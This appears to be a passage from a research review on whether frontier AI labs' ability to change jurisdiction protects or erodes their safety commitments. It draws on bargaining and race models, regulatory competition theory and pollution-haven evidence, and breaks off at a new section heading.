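# Does the ability of frontier AI labs to change country strengthen or erode their safety commitments?

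## What a lab can move, and what counts as a safety commitment

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes these as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon. Only a handful of companies have the money and computing power to build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and most are American. These companies have chosen some of the limits on what they may build and release, and governments have set others.

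Jurisdictional mobility is a lab's ability to change which government's law and power it is subject to. It is unclear whether a lab that could leave its country would keep its safety commitments better or worse than one that could not.

One answer is that mobility protects safety commitments. A government may want a lab to drop a red line, meaning a use or action that the lab says it will refuse no matter who asks. If the lab could operate elsewhere, it has less to lose by refusing, and a government that wants to keep the lab has a reason not to push. The lab may not have to move, because an exit threat, which is a stated or understood warning that it will leave unless the government changes course, may be enough. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an early 2026 essay addressed to America's allies, Leicht wants those allies to become in the long run "a credible threat if the U.S. overreaches".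 The Garrison Center's opinion piece *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* argues more bluntly that AI firms should move.

The rival answer is that mobility starts a race to lax jurisdictions. On this account, the government wants tighter limits than the lab does, and it either softens its rules to keep the lab or loses it to a country with weaker ones. Other governments then loosen their rules to compete. The worry has some precedent. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, mentions that AI companies have already tried to use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation.

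The threat is the same in both stories, but they differ in who wanted the stricter limit. In 2026 American labs dealt with governments that wanted looser limits and governments that wanted stricter ones. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets Washington direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic change its terms of service, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

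### The parts of a lab

A frontier lab has at least six parts that can be in different places and move at different speeds. People who talk about a lab "leaving" tend to treat it as a single unit. Leicht complains that they picture a software company, a group of clever engineers who might be persuaded to prefer Paris to San Francisco.

A lab's legal seat is its place of incorporation, which normally determines what duties the directors owe and to whom. Its headquarters is where the executives work. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is incorporated in Delaware but has its headquarters in California. Because of that incorporation, Delaware's attorney general spent more than a year reviewing the company's restructuring before declaring no objection (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

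Staff are probably the easiest part of a lab to move. In the discussion beneath *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the post's author grants that American staff could move abroad, even to join foreign companies, but thinks they could not take the company's intellectual property with them. The most valuable part of that property is the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. Weights are data, so they are physically easy to copy, but a government can restrict who may lawfully use them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. By Anthropic's account, quoted by The Garrison Center, the order covered the company's own foreign employees, including those inside the United States.

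A lab also needs compute, the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run its models. Compute is hard to move, and it matters more than the office. Leicht calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". The last part is money, meaning investors and a stock exchange listing. Leicht, writing while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, expected that a move abroad would force the company to win over underwriters and investors from scratch, on an exchange with less capital.

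### Redomiciling, relocation and market withdrawal

A lab's home state is the country, or the state within a country, where it is now based. An American lab therefore has two home governments, and a move may free it from the power of one without changing the power of the other.

Redomiciling means changing the place of legal incorporation, with or without moving people or machines. Suppose OpenAI exchanged its Delaware charter for one from another American state and kept its California offices. Delaware would lose most of its authority over the directors' conduct, while the federal government would lose none of its power. California would lose much less than Delaware because its charity law also applies to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI explains. The division of power between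 the two states is open to argument. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) listed the choice between California and Delaware law among the points its critics were raising against it.

A lab that moved its legal home abroad but left its chips in America might find that the move backfired, because it would still need American permission to use them. Leicht thinks the US government could quite easily place export controls on both the chips and remote access to them.

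Physical relocation moves a lab's people, its machines and the place where it makes decisions. It threatens the home government's control more than other kinds of move do, provided the lab moves enough of its operations. According to Redwood Research, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property to become fully independent of the US government. If a lab sent its executives to Toronto but kept renting American cloud servers, the US government could still enforce restrictions through the cloud providers. A move from San Francisco to Austin would weaken California's control over the lab but not the federal government's.

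Relocation also gives the host state, meaning the country or state that receives the lab or tries to attract it, some of the leverage that the home state loses. Leicht presents this as a selling point for hosts, because a country with a lab's data centres on its soil can hold the lab to its contracts by threatening to shut those data centres down. He expects labs to accept the risk because any government can do the same to data centres in its territory, so spreading them across countries is a hedge. That seems right, but the lab ends up answering to more governments, and nothing guarantees that the new one will be more willing to accept its safety limits.

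In a market withdrawal, the lab stays in its home country but stops selling in another. The home state keeps all its power over the lab. The government of the market the lab has left loses power over it, and residents there lose the product.

Withdrawal matters because market-based rules bind anyone who sells in a territory, wherever the seller is based. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act. Its *Article 2* covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or outside it, and providers of AI systems elsewhere if people use the systems' output in the Union. A lab that moved from California to Singapore would keep the same duties under such a law unless it gave up its European customers.

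A market-based rule applies mainly to what a lab sells. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a lab outside Europe that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house generally falls outside the Act. The Act also exempts AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use.

American state laws mix the two approaches. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, without specifying a location, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Either law might therefore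 still apply to a lab that moved its offices to another state but kept serving local customers. How far either law could reach is uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) notes that the US Constitution restricts state laws that reach beyond state borders, and that few people have asked whether certain AI laws exceed that limit.

### Safety commitments and who can enforce them

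A safety commitment is any promise or duty that limits what a lab builds, releases or permits. Very different parties enforce these commitments, and a move abroad affects each commitment differently.

The loosest commitments are the promises a lab makes to itself and the public. Anthropic's red lines in its dispute with the Pentagon are one example. AI-Radar's *Anthropic's Standoff with Washington* reports that the company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Another example is the published safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for halting a model's deployment,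 and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Meta, for example, promised to stop development if a model reached the company's critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the danger.

Usually only the company can enforce a promise like that. The company can also rewrite it, and all twelve frameworks provide for revision. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, concluded in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection without government intervention. But because a voluntary promise doesn't depend on any government, a lab can keep or drop it in any country.

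Legal duties have an outside enforcer. California's SB 53 requires a lab with yearly revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The lab must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, about 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a lab just above the threshold. In New York, the attorney general and a new office within the Department of Financial Services enforce the state's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

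Under these statutes, a lab's legal duties consist largely of promises it writes itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and then checks their claims. The weakness is that a lab can promise less. OpenAI published a separate framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the new framework omits a pledge from OpenAI's older voluntary one to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. If that reading is right, California can fine OpenAI for violating the new framework but has no obvious way to fine it for breaking the omitted pledge.

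SB 53 would also do little to help a lab that wanted to refuse a Pentagon demand. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

A third kind of commitment rests on corporate or charity law. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the memorandum with the California Attorney General. On safety and security matters, the directors of its for-profit arm must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee seems to use its power, since its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, though Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee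 has dedicated staff.

The nonprofit's board can enforce these terms by appointing and removing the for-profit arm's directors, and California's attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum also sets mild limits on leaving the state. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties and the nonprofit's mission, and to give 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move them. The list of events that require notice does not mention reincorporating outside Delaware. But the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing, so on paper the safety terms would still apply if OpenAI moved.

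### Whose standard is stricter, and could the lab really go?

Whether a lab's threat to leave protects or weakens safety depends first on whether the lab's standard or the government's is stricter, and that varies by subject. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, finds that the European Union's rules are broader than any American state's. They cover smaller models and include risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The EU's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A lab trying to reduce its public-safety duties would therefore gain nothing by moving from California to France. Rules also differ within the United States. Illinois requires outside evaluation of models, while California only requires labs to disclose whether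 they used it.

A lab that refuses to build autonomous weapons may hold itself to a stricter standard than either the EU's AI Act, which exempts military use, or SB 53, which defers to federal contracts. A European host country could protect that refusal by not asking the lab to abandon it, but the AI Act would not require the lab to keep it.

The other question is whether the departure is credible. Redwood Research argues that the US government could block a frontier lab's exit and probably would, leaving the lab without leverage. Leicht largely agrees about the near term, arguing that an offer from abroad gives a lab no leverage if Washington knows the lab cannot accept it. If they are right, threatening Washington with exit can neither protect a red line nor start a race. But their argument is about leaving the United States, and it rests on chips, export controls and access to American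 finance. None of those stops a lab from moving its headquarters out of California or closing its service to Europeans.

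## Bargaining and race models of the threat to leave

The usual terms for discussing threats to leave come from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When Hirschman (1978) applied the idea to governments in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he found an old disagreement about mobile wealth that closely resembles the current one about mobile AI labs.

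In the eighteenth century Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace, because rulers who could no longer seize that wealth had to govern more sensibly. Adam Smith observed that a landowner has to stay where the land is, while the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and will move it to escape a burdensome tax. Hirschman thought that by the 1970s the same mobility had become a menace. Capital often fled governments that wanted to tax the privileges of the rich or share growth more evenly, and the threat of flight could block such reforms.

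Hirschman expected exit to be less effective in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go and so put their effort into influencing opinion and policy. If that is right, we would expect American labs to lobby Washington more often than they threaten to leave the country. In a separate essay, he admitted that his original book had treated exit as generally costless and voice as costly. For a frontier lab, exit probably costs more than voice, since lobbyists are much cheaper than data centres.

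### When a government gives way

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game. In it, a government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. Putting up with it is worth 0 to the citizen and leaving is worth E. The government gets an extra benefit if the citizen stays, such as tax revenue or political support. If the citizen protests, the government either gives the thing back or ignores the protest, in which case the citizen decides whether to leave.

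The government gives way only if two conditions hold. E must be above 0, since otherwise the citizen's threat to leave is not credible. The government must also value the citizen's staying at more than 1, the value of what it took. Otherwise it keeps what it took and lets the citizen leave, even if the threat is credible.

For a lab, the second condition depends heavily on its competitors. If the Pentagon wants a model without a particular red line and another American lab will supply one, the government loses little if the stricter lab leaves, no matter how easily it could move.

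Clark and colleagues also use "exit" more broadly than usual, to cover any withdrawal of loyalty, including moving money or voting against the government. A lab that stays in San Francisco but turns down a military contract has exited in this sense, and may have some leverage even if it can't move.

In a longer version of the game, the government decides at the start whether to take anything. If it depends on a citizen who could leave, it takes nothing, and no one has to make a threat. This makes it hard to measure the power of exit by counting public threats, because the most effective ones may never become public. When the citizen is unsure how much the government depends on her, she may protest, be ignored, and leave. Public disputes are therefore more likely when one side has misjudged the other.

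### A lab, a home state and a host

A simple bargaining model shows how a lab's threat to leave affects safety. Safety standards in the model range from 0 (no limits) to 10 (the strictest). The lab prefers L, its home state prefers H, and a host state would apply F. The standard the lab faces at home is s. Moving costs the lab c, and each point between L and the standard it works under costs it v.

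Staying costs the lab v|s − L|. Leaving costs it v|F − L| + c. Dividing both by v, the lab stays while

|s − L| ≤ |F − L| + c/v.

The right-hand side is the home state's leeway, or how many points from L it can set s before the lab leaves. The term c/v is the moving cost in points of safety. We assume for now that the home state would rather compromise than lose the lab, so it sets s as close to H as its leeway allows.

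A strict lab with L = 8 might have a home state that wants 3 and a host that would let it work at 8. If c/v = 2, the leeway is 0 + 2 = 2, so the home state can push the lab down only to 6. A lax lab with L = 3 might have a home state that wants 8 and a host that would apply 2. With the same c/v, the leeway is 1 + 2 = 3, so the home state can raise the lab only to 6. If c/v rises to 6, the home state can move the strict lab to 3 and the lax lab to 8.

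| | L | H | F | c/v | Rule at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lab, cheap move | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Strict lab, costly move | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Lax lab, cheap move | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Lax lab, costly move | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Mobility raises safety by three points for the strict lab and lowers it by two for the lax one. The direction differs only because the labs prefer different standards. Clark and colleagues make the same point about the citizen in their model. The government may have taken away her ability to exploit other people, so there is nothing inherently good about a government that gives way to her.

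A high c/v can mean that moving is expensive or that the lab cares little about its standard. If the strict lab cared twice as much, c/v would fall from 2 to 1 and the state could push the lab only to 7. So a lab that stays and gives in may have been able to leave but valued its red line at less than the cost of moving.

The two cases differ in a way the scale doesn't show. Most safety laws set a minimum, and a lab that wants to work at 8 can still do so under a minimum of 3. To push that lab below 8, a government has to order it to drop a limit, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic. The strict lab therefore needs a host that won't give such an order, whether or not the host's laws are strict. A country with no AI safety law and no wish to commandeer labs would suit both the strict lab and the lax one. If the host's 2 is only a minimum, the lax lab can work there at its preferred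 3, which cuts its home state's leeway to 2 and lowers the rule at home to 5.

The result also depends on the assumption that the home state would compromise. To keep the strict lab, the government must accept a standard of 6 instead of 3, a concession of three points. If the lab's presence is worth only two points to the government, it will insist on 3 and the lab will leave. The lab keeps its standard of 8 abroad, but the government can still buy from a rival at 3, so leaving does not prevent the use the lab objected to.

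### Competing hosts and tax competition

With several possible hosts, the lab compares its home with the best offer, so the leeway becomes the smallest value of |F − L| + c/v among the hosts. An extra host can therefore only help the lab. If a second host offers the lax lab exactly 3, its home state cannot raise it above 5. If that host adds a subsidy worth one point, the limit falls to 4. The same subsidy to the strict lab would stop its home state from pushing it below 7. Hosts that compete for a lab move towards what the lab wants, so competition causes a race to the bottom only if the lab wants lower standards.

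The home state can also bid, and a payment worth one point gives it one more point of leeway. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) uses this idea in a plan to limit AI companies' computing operations. The plan assumes that companies would relocate if they had to buy their allowances, a problem the paper calls "AI leakage", so it would give the allowances away. Whether firms move that readily is a question for statistical studies.

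Economists usually model a race between governments as competition over taxes. George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, and separately John Wilson, published the standard version in 1986. In this model, a fixed stock of capital moves freely among many small regions until it earns the same after-tax return everywhere. Each region taxes the capital within it to pay for public services.

Suppose a region taxes each of its 100 data centres at 10. If it raises the tax to 11 and five leave, its revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,045 instead of 1,100. The region counts the five as a loss, even though its neighbours have gained them. Every region reasons this way, so they all set lower taxes and provide fewer services than their residents would choose if the regions acted together. If they all raised taxes together, the data centres would have nowhere better to go. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026)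 applies this reasoning to taxes on data centres and predicts that they will push computation into other states or countries unless those places adopt the tax too.

The result assumes that governments want what their residents want. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1980 that competition between governments is a useful restraint if they would otherwise tax for their own benefit. Montesquieu made the same argument, and it is also the case for letting a lab escape a government that wants to misuse the lab's models.

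Tax competition models fit the lax lab well but the strict lab poorly, because they assume that owners of capital always prefer a lower tax. Frontier labs are also few and large, so a country with one lab either keeps it or loses it, whereas a small region in the tax model loses its capital gradually. That could make a government more anxious to please the lab or more determined to stop it from leaving.

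### Blocked departures and broken promises by hosts

Hirschman describes two governments that faced a damaging outflow of people. Ireland adopted a national economic plan in 1958 to give people reasons to stay, and East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. If a lab threatens to leave, its home state can likewise offer it better terms or try to stop it.

Suppose the government blocks a departure with probability p, and the lab must spend c before it finds out. With probability p it has paid for the move and still lives under s. The home state's leeway becomes

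|F − L| + c/(v(1 − p)).

At p = 1/2, a move worth two points counts as four, and the state can push the strict lab down to 4 and raise the lax one to 8. At p = 3/4, the state gets the outcome it wants from both labs.

If a failed attempt to leave did the lab no harm, the lab might as well try, whatever the value of p. The possibility of a block would still strengthen the government's position, because it has less to fear from a threat that will probably fail. A government with a one-in-four chance of losing the lab should concede a quarter as much as one that is certain to lose it. Redwood Research's argument about leaving the United States amounts to a claim that p is close to 1, which the law may or may not support.

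Moving can also weaken a company's bargaining position with its new host country. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain between multinational companies and their host countries. Before a company digs a mine, it can choose among countries, and governments offer it good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can demand more.

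Data centres are much like mines in this respect. Suppose the strict lab accepts a host's offer of 8 and builds there, and that it would lose 5 points by moving again. Even if a third country still offers 8, the host can now push the lab down to 3, which is what the lab left home to avoid.

A lab that expects this will discount the host's offer while it is still bargaining at home. If it expects to end up at 3, F is really 3. Its home state's leeway is then 5 + 2, more than enough to impose 3 without losing the lab. A host that can't bind itself therefore weakens the threat to leave before anyone has moved. The lax lab has the opposite worry, that a permissive host will become strict once the lab has built there. Spreading data centres across countries, as Leicht suggests, would reduce the problem, as would renting them. An investment treaty with outside arbitrators might also help, if it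 covered the demand in question.

All this assumes that the host will come to want something different from the lab. A host that shares the lab's standard has no reason to exploit its power, but data centres last longer than most governments, and a later government may not share that standard.

### Rules that follow the lab

A lab can escape a market-based rule only by giving up the market as well as moving. If the lab loses w by giving up the market, the home state's leeway grows to |F − L| + (c + w)/v. For the lax lab, a market worth four points raises the leeway from 3 to 7, which lets the state get its 8.

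The same rule barely affects the strict lab, since a minimum standard for products does not stop a company from exceeding it. A government that wants looser limits can refuse to buy from the lab, wherever it is based, but the lab can keep its limits by giving up that revenue. Market-based rules therefore weaken the lax lab's threat to leave but largely preserve the strict lab's. This is an advantage over trying to block departures, which weakens both threats.

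Markets with strict rules can also raise standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell in its very large market. Congress later moved the national standard towards California's. A firm that has paid to meet a strict standard also has a motive to see others bound by it. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for America, for example, supported tighter European rules, which cost them less than they cost their rivals.

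This mechanism works only if the market is too large to abandon and making one version of the product is cheaper than making several. It also works better for rules about the product than for rules about how a company makes it. AI labs only partly meet these conditions. Training a separate model for each market would be very expensive, but withholding a feature or delaying a release in one region costs little. Control over market access also gives a regulator little power over a model that a lab trains and uses internally, as the exemptions in the EU's AI Act show.

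Customers may push labs somewhat toward safety even without a regulator. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build on a lab's AI and bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for access to a safer system. Competition among these companies generally leads the lab to invest more in safety. The model treats the companies as alike, and its result depends on buyers bearing the cost of failures, so it gives no reason to expect the same effect where failures mainly hurt third parties.

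### Promises and the courts that enforce them

The bargaining model has so far kept L fixed, but the standard a lab would choose changes over time. Suppose a lab promises in 2025 to work at 8, and a court in its home state can hold it to that. By 2027 competition has lowered the standard it would choose to 3. The court now has the role of a home state with H = 8. With a host at 2, the lab can bargain its promise down to 6 if moving costs are worth two points, but the promise stays at 8 if they are worth six.

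If Washington had ordered the same lab down to 3 in 2025, when it still wanted 8, a low moving cost c would have helped the lab. A low c helps a lab resist governments but makes its promises less believable, because it also makes it easier for the lab to act on what it wants now instead of what it promised earlier.

OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general partly addresses this problem because its safety terms formally survive a change of headquarters. But a court can enforce those terms only if it can reach the company's people or assets. A lab that wanted to stay mobile and keep its commitments credible could give enforcement rights to parties in several countries, so that no single move would let it escape those commitments.

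### Race models

Competition is the main reason to expect a lab's preferred standard to fall. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an influential early paper, models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

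A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is easy to derive. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth e times the safety level. Against that, the team wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

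safety level = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster is as likely as not. With five teams the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears.

The risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, a one-in-three risk when each team knows only its own, and a risk of about 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but it can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

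Armstrong and colleagues' model has no governments and nowhere to move, so relocation could matter only by changing the number of teams, their enmity or what they know. Relocation adds a team if some of a lab's staff leave to start a rival abroad, but not if the whole lab moves. Moving to a country that the lab's original country distrusts would probably raise enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hits every firm equally, so moving would not protect a lab.

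Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a more detailed account of why a lab would go faster than it should. Each lab chooses how much compute to spend on making its models more capable. A lab accepts another month's delay only if that month removes enough danger, and Gan calls the required amount the lab's hurdle. For N racing labs the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

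Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of it. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25 per cent, because all the danger is counted and one of the labs wins the prize anyway. In Gan's baseline, racing labs get from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

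Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore explains a fast race without showing that one must occur. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour.

Two of the results bear on mobility. First, when one lab holds back, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than a rule for everyone would bring. A strict lab that moves abroad to protect its standard may therefore reduce the total risk only slightly, even if it succeeds. Second, each lab under a common rule would gain by speeding up again. Each is then in the lax lab's position, with a large gap between what the rule demands and what it would choose, so easy relocation would be especially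 damaging to a common rule on speed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe is. The catastrophe falls on leader and follower alike, so it cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second. In Gan's model it does not cancel out, because a lab that slows down lowers the shared danger a little. Much depends on whether a single lab believes its own restraint changes the odds of disaster. A lab that does not believe this has no lower limit on the safety standard it prefers, and the ability to change country would only help it go lower.

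### Races between governments

Governments can loosen their rules in response to one another even if no lab can move. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. A government that holds this belief fears losing its lead, even if no company would leave. In the bargaining model, this fear lowers H directly, with no change in c.

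Abiri argues that countries gain very little by deregulating. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way would soon vanish. He adds that clear rules often help companies to innovate, and that unregulated AI creates security threats of its own. These are good reasons for governments not to race, but governments may race anyway, and Abiri himself thinks the belief in deregulation survives because it suits companies and politicians.

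*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same fear with a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A government can therefore be somewhat more cautious than its raw lead suggests, but not for long.

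Some domestic safety rules raise the global risk in this model. A monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader safer but slows it late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. A home state might then have a safety reason to relax a rule, which the scale from 0 to 10 can't represent. This result assumes that the follower keeps racing. If both countries pause and can check on each other, both can gain.

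It is unsettled whether governments will undercut one another to attract AI companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among its open research questions.

### Models of AI regulation without an exit

The best-known recent models of AI regulation do not let companies move. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users deciding whether to trust an AI system, developers deciding whether to make it safe, and regulators deciding whether to enforce the rules. Each group copies whichever behaviour benefits it most. In the basic version, enforcement costs the regulator money and brings it nothing, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying, however severe the official penalties are.

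The model has two remedies. Governments can reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this can produce a cycle. Enforcement makes developers comply, regulators then find little to catch and relax, and unsafe products return. Users can also refuse to trust any system whose regulator has a bad reputation, which works well when enforcement is cheap but fails when it is expensive. Because enforcement can lapse, a home state's H may overstate the rule a lab faces, and a lab may not need to leave a country that doesn't enforce its law.

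Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that companies might relocate to avoid burdensome rules, but they leave this to later work, for which they propose a model of regulatory "islands" that compete for developers and copy one another. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a follow-up that used language models as the players, also left out relocation and competition between regulators. Adding relocation to one of the 2024 examples shows its likely effect. In that example, safety costs a developer 0.5 and the penalty for skipping it is 1.5, so the developer complies under full enforcement. If it could move for 0.4 to a place with no enforcement and keep its customers, it would move, and a higher penalty would not stop it.

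In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) look at how a lab that builds a general-purpose model shares the work of safety with companies that adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety minimum that applies only to the adapting companies can make the final product less safe, because the lab knows they must reach the minimum and so spends less on safety, leaving them to make up the difference. Suitable minimums for both the lab and the companies can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

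This model has one regulator. A company that dislikes the rules can abandon the product and earn nothing, but it can't take the product elsewhere. If the lab had a profitable place to go, it would accept less regulation before leaving. Its departure could also change which kind of regulation remained. Suppose a country regulates both the lab and the companies that adapt its model, and the lab moves abroad, beyond the reach of the rule. Only the adapting companies still have to meet a minimum, an arrangement that Laufer and colleagues found could backfire, and the country has reached it without repealing anything. A market-based rule that still applied to the lab after it moved would prevent this.

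## Statistical studies of how rules and subsidies move firms

A race between governments towards weaker rules requires that strict rules drive firms away and that governments loosen their rules to keep or attract firms. There are too few frontier labs to study either effect statistically, but economists have decades of data on factories, company charters and subsidies.

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), a review of research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance, concluded that firms rarely move in response to differences in regulation, but that governments also set their rules to influence those moves. According to Lamoreaux's *Antitrust Regulation*, the review grew out of a 2008 exchange between Naomi Lamoreaux, an economic historian, and the American congressman Barney Frank. Frank had described how effectively businesses fought new regulations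 by claiming that the cost would force them to move. When Lamoreaux asked whether Congress could assess those threats, he said legislators needed scholars' help with such questions.

### Pollution rules and trade

Much of the evidence on whether strict rules drive firms away comes from pollution control. The "pollution haven" hypothesis predicts that polluting industries will move to places with lax environmental rules. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, tested it on about 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. They compared what each industry spent on pollution control, as a share of the value it added, with its net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico and Canada. If strict rules push production abroad, net imports should rise.

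A simple comparison between industries is misleading. America tended to import relatively clean goods from Mexico and relatively dirty ones from Canada, although Canada presumably had the stricter rules. This was probably because Mexico had cheap labour and Canada had natural resources. Levinson and Taylor therefore followed each industry over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between industries. They found that a 1 per cent rise in an industry's pollution costs was associated with a rise in net imports of 0.2 per cent from Mexico and 0.4 per cent from Canada.

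These figures are probably too low. If the dirtiest part of an industry moves abroad, the average pollution cost of what remains in America falls just as imports rise, which hides the effect. Levinson and Taylor corrected for this by using only the changes in cost that they could predict from conditions in the states where each industry operated, such as incomes and pollution from other industries. The estimates rose to 0.4 per cent for Mexico and 0.6 per cent for Canada.

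For the average industry, the growth in pollution costs over the decade added about $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, roughly a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. The effect was much larger in industries where costs rose most. In a 2004 version of the paper, regulation accounted for more than half of the growth in trade for the twenty most affected industries.

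Rising imports don't prove that any firm moved. An American manufacturer may have opened a plant in Ontario, or a Canadian rival may have grown while the American one shrank. *Pollution Havens* (2022) notes that studies of this kind do not consider how or where American policy changes production abroad. The distinction matters for AI because labs in a strict home state could lose ground to foreign labs even if they could not leave.

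### Moves within a country and moves abroad

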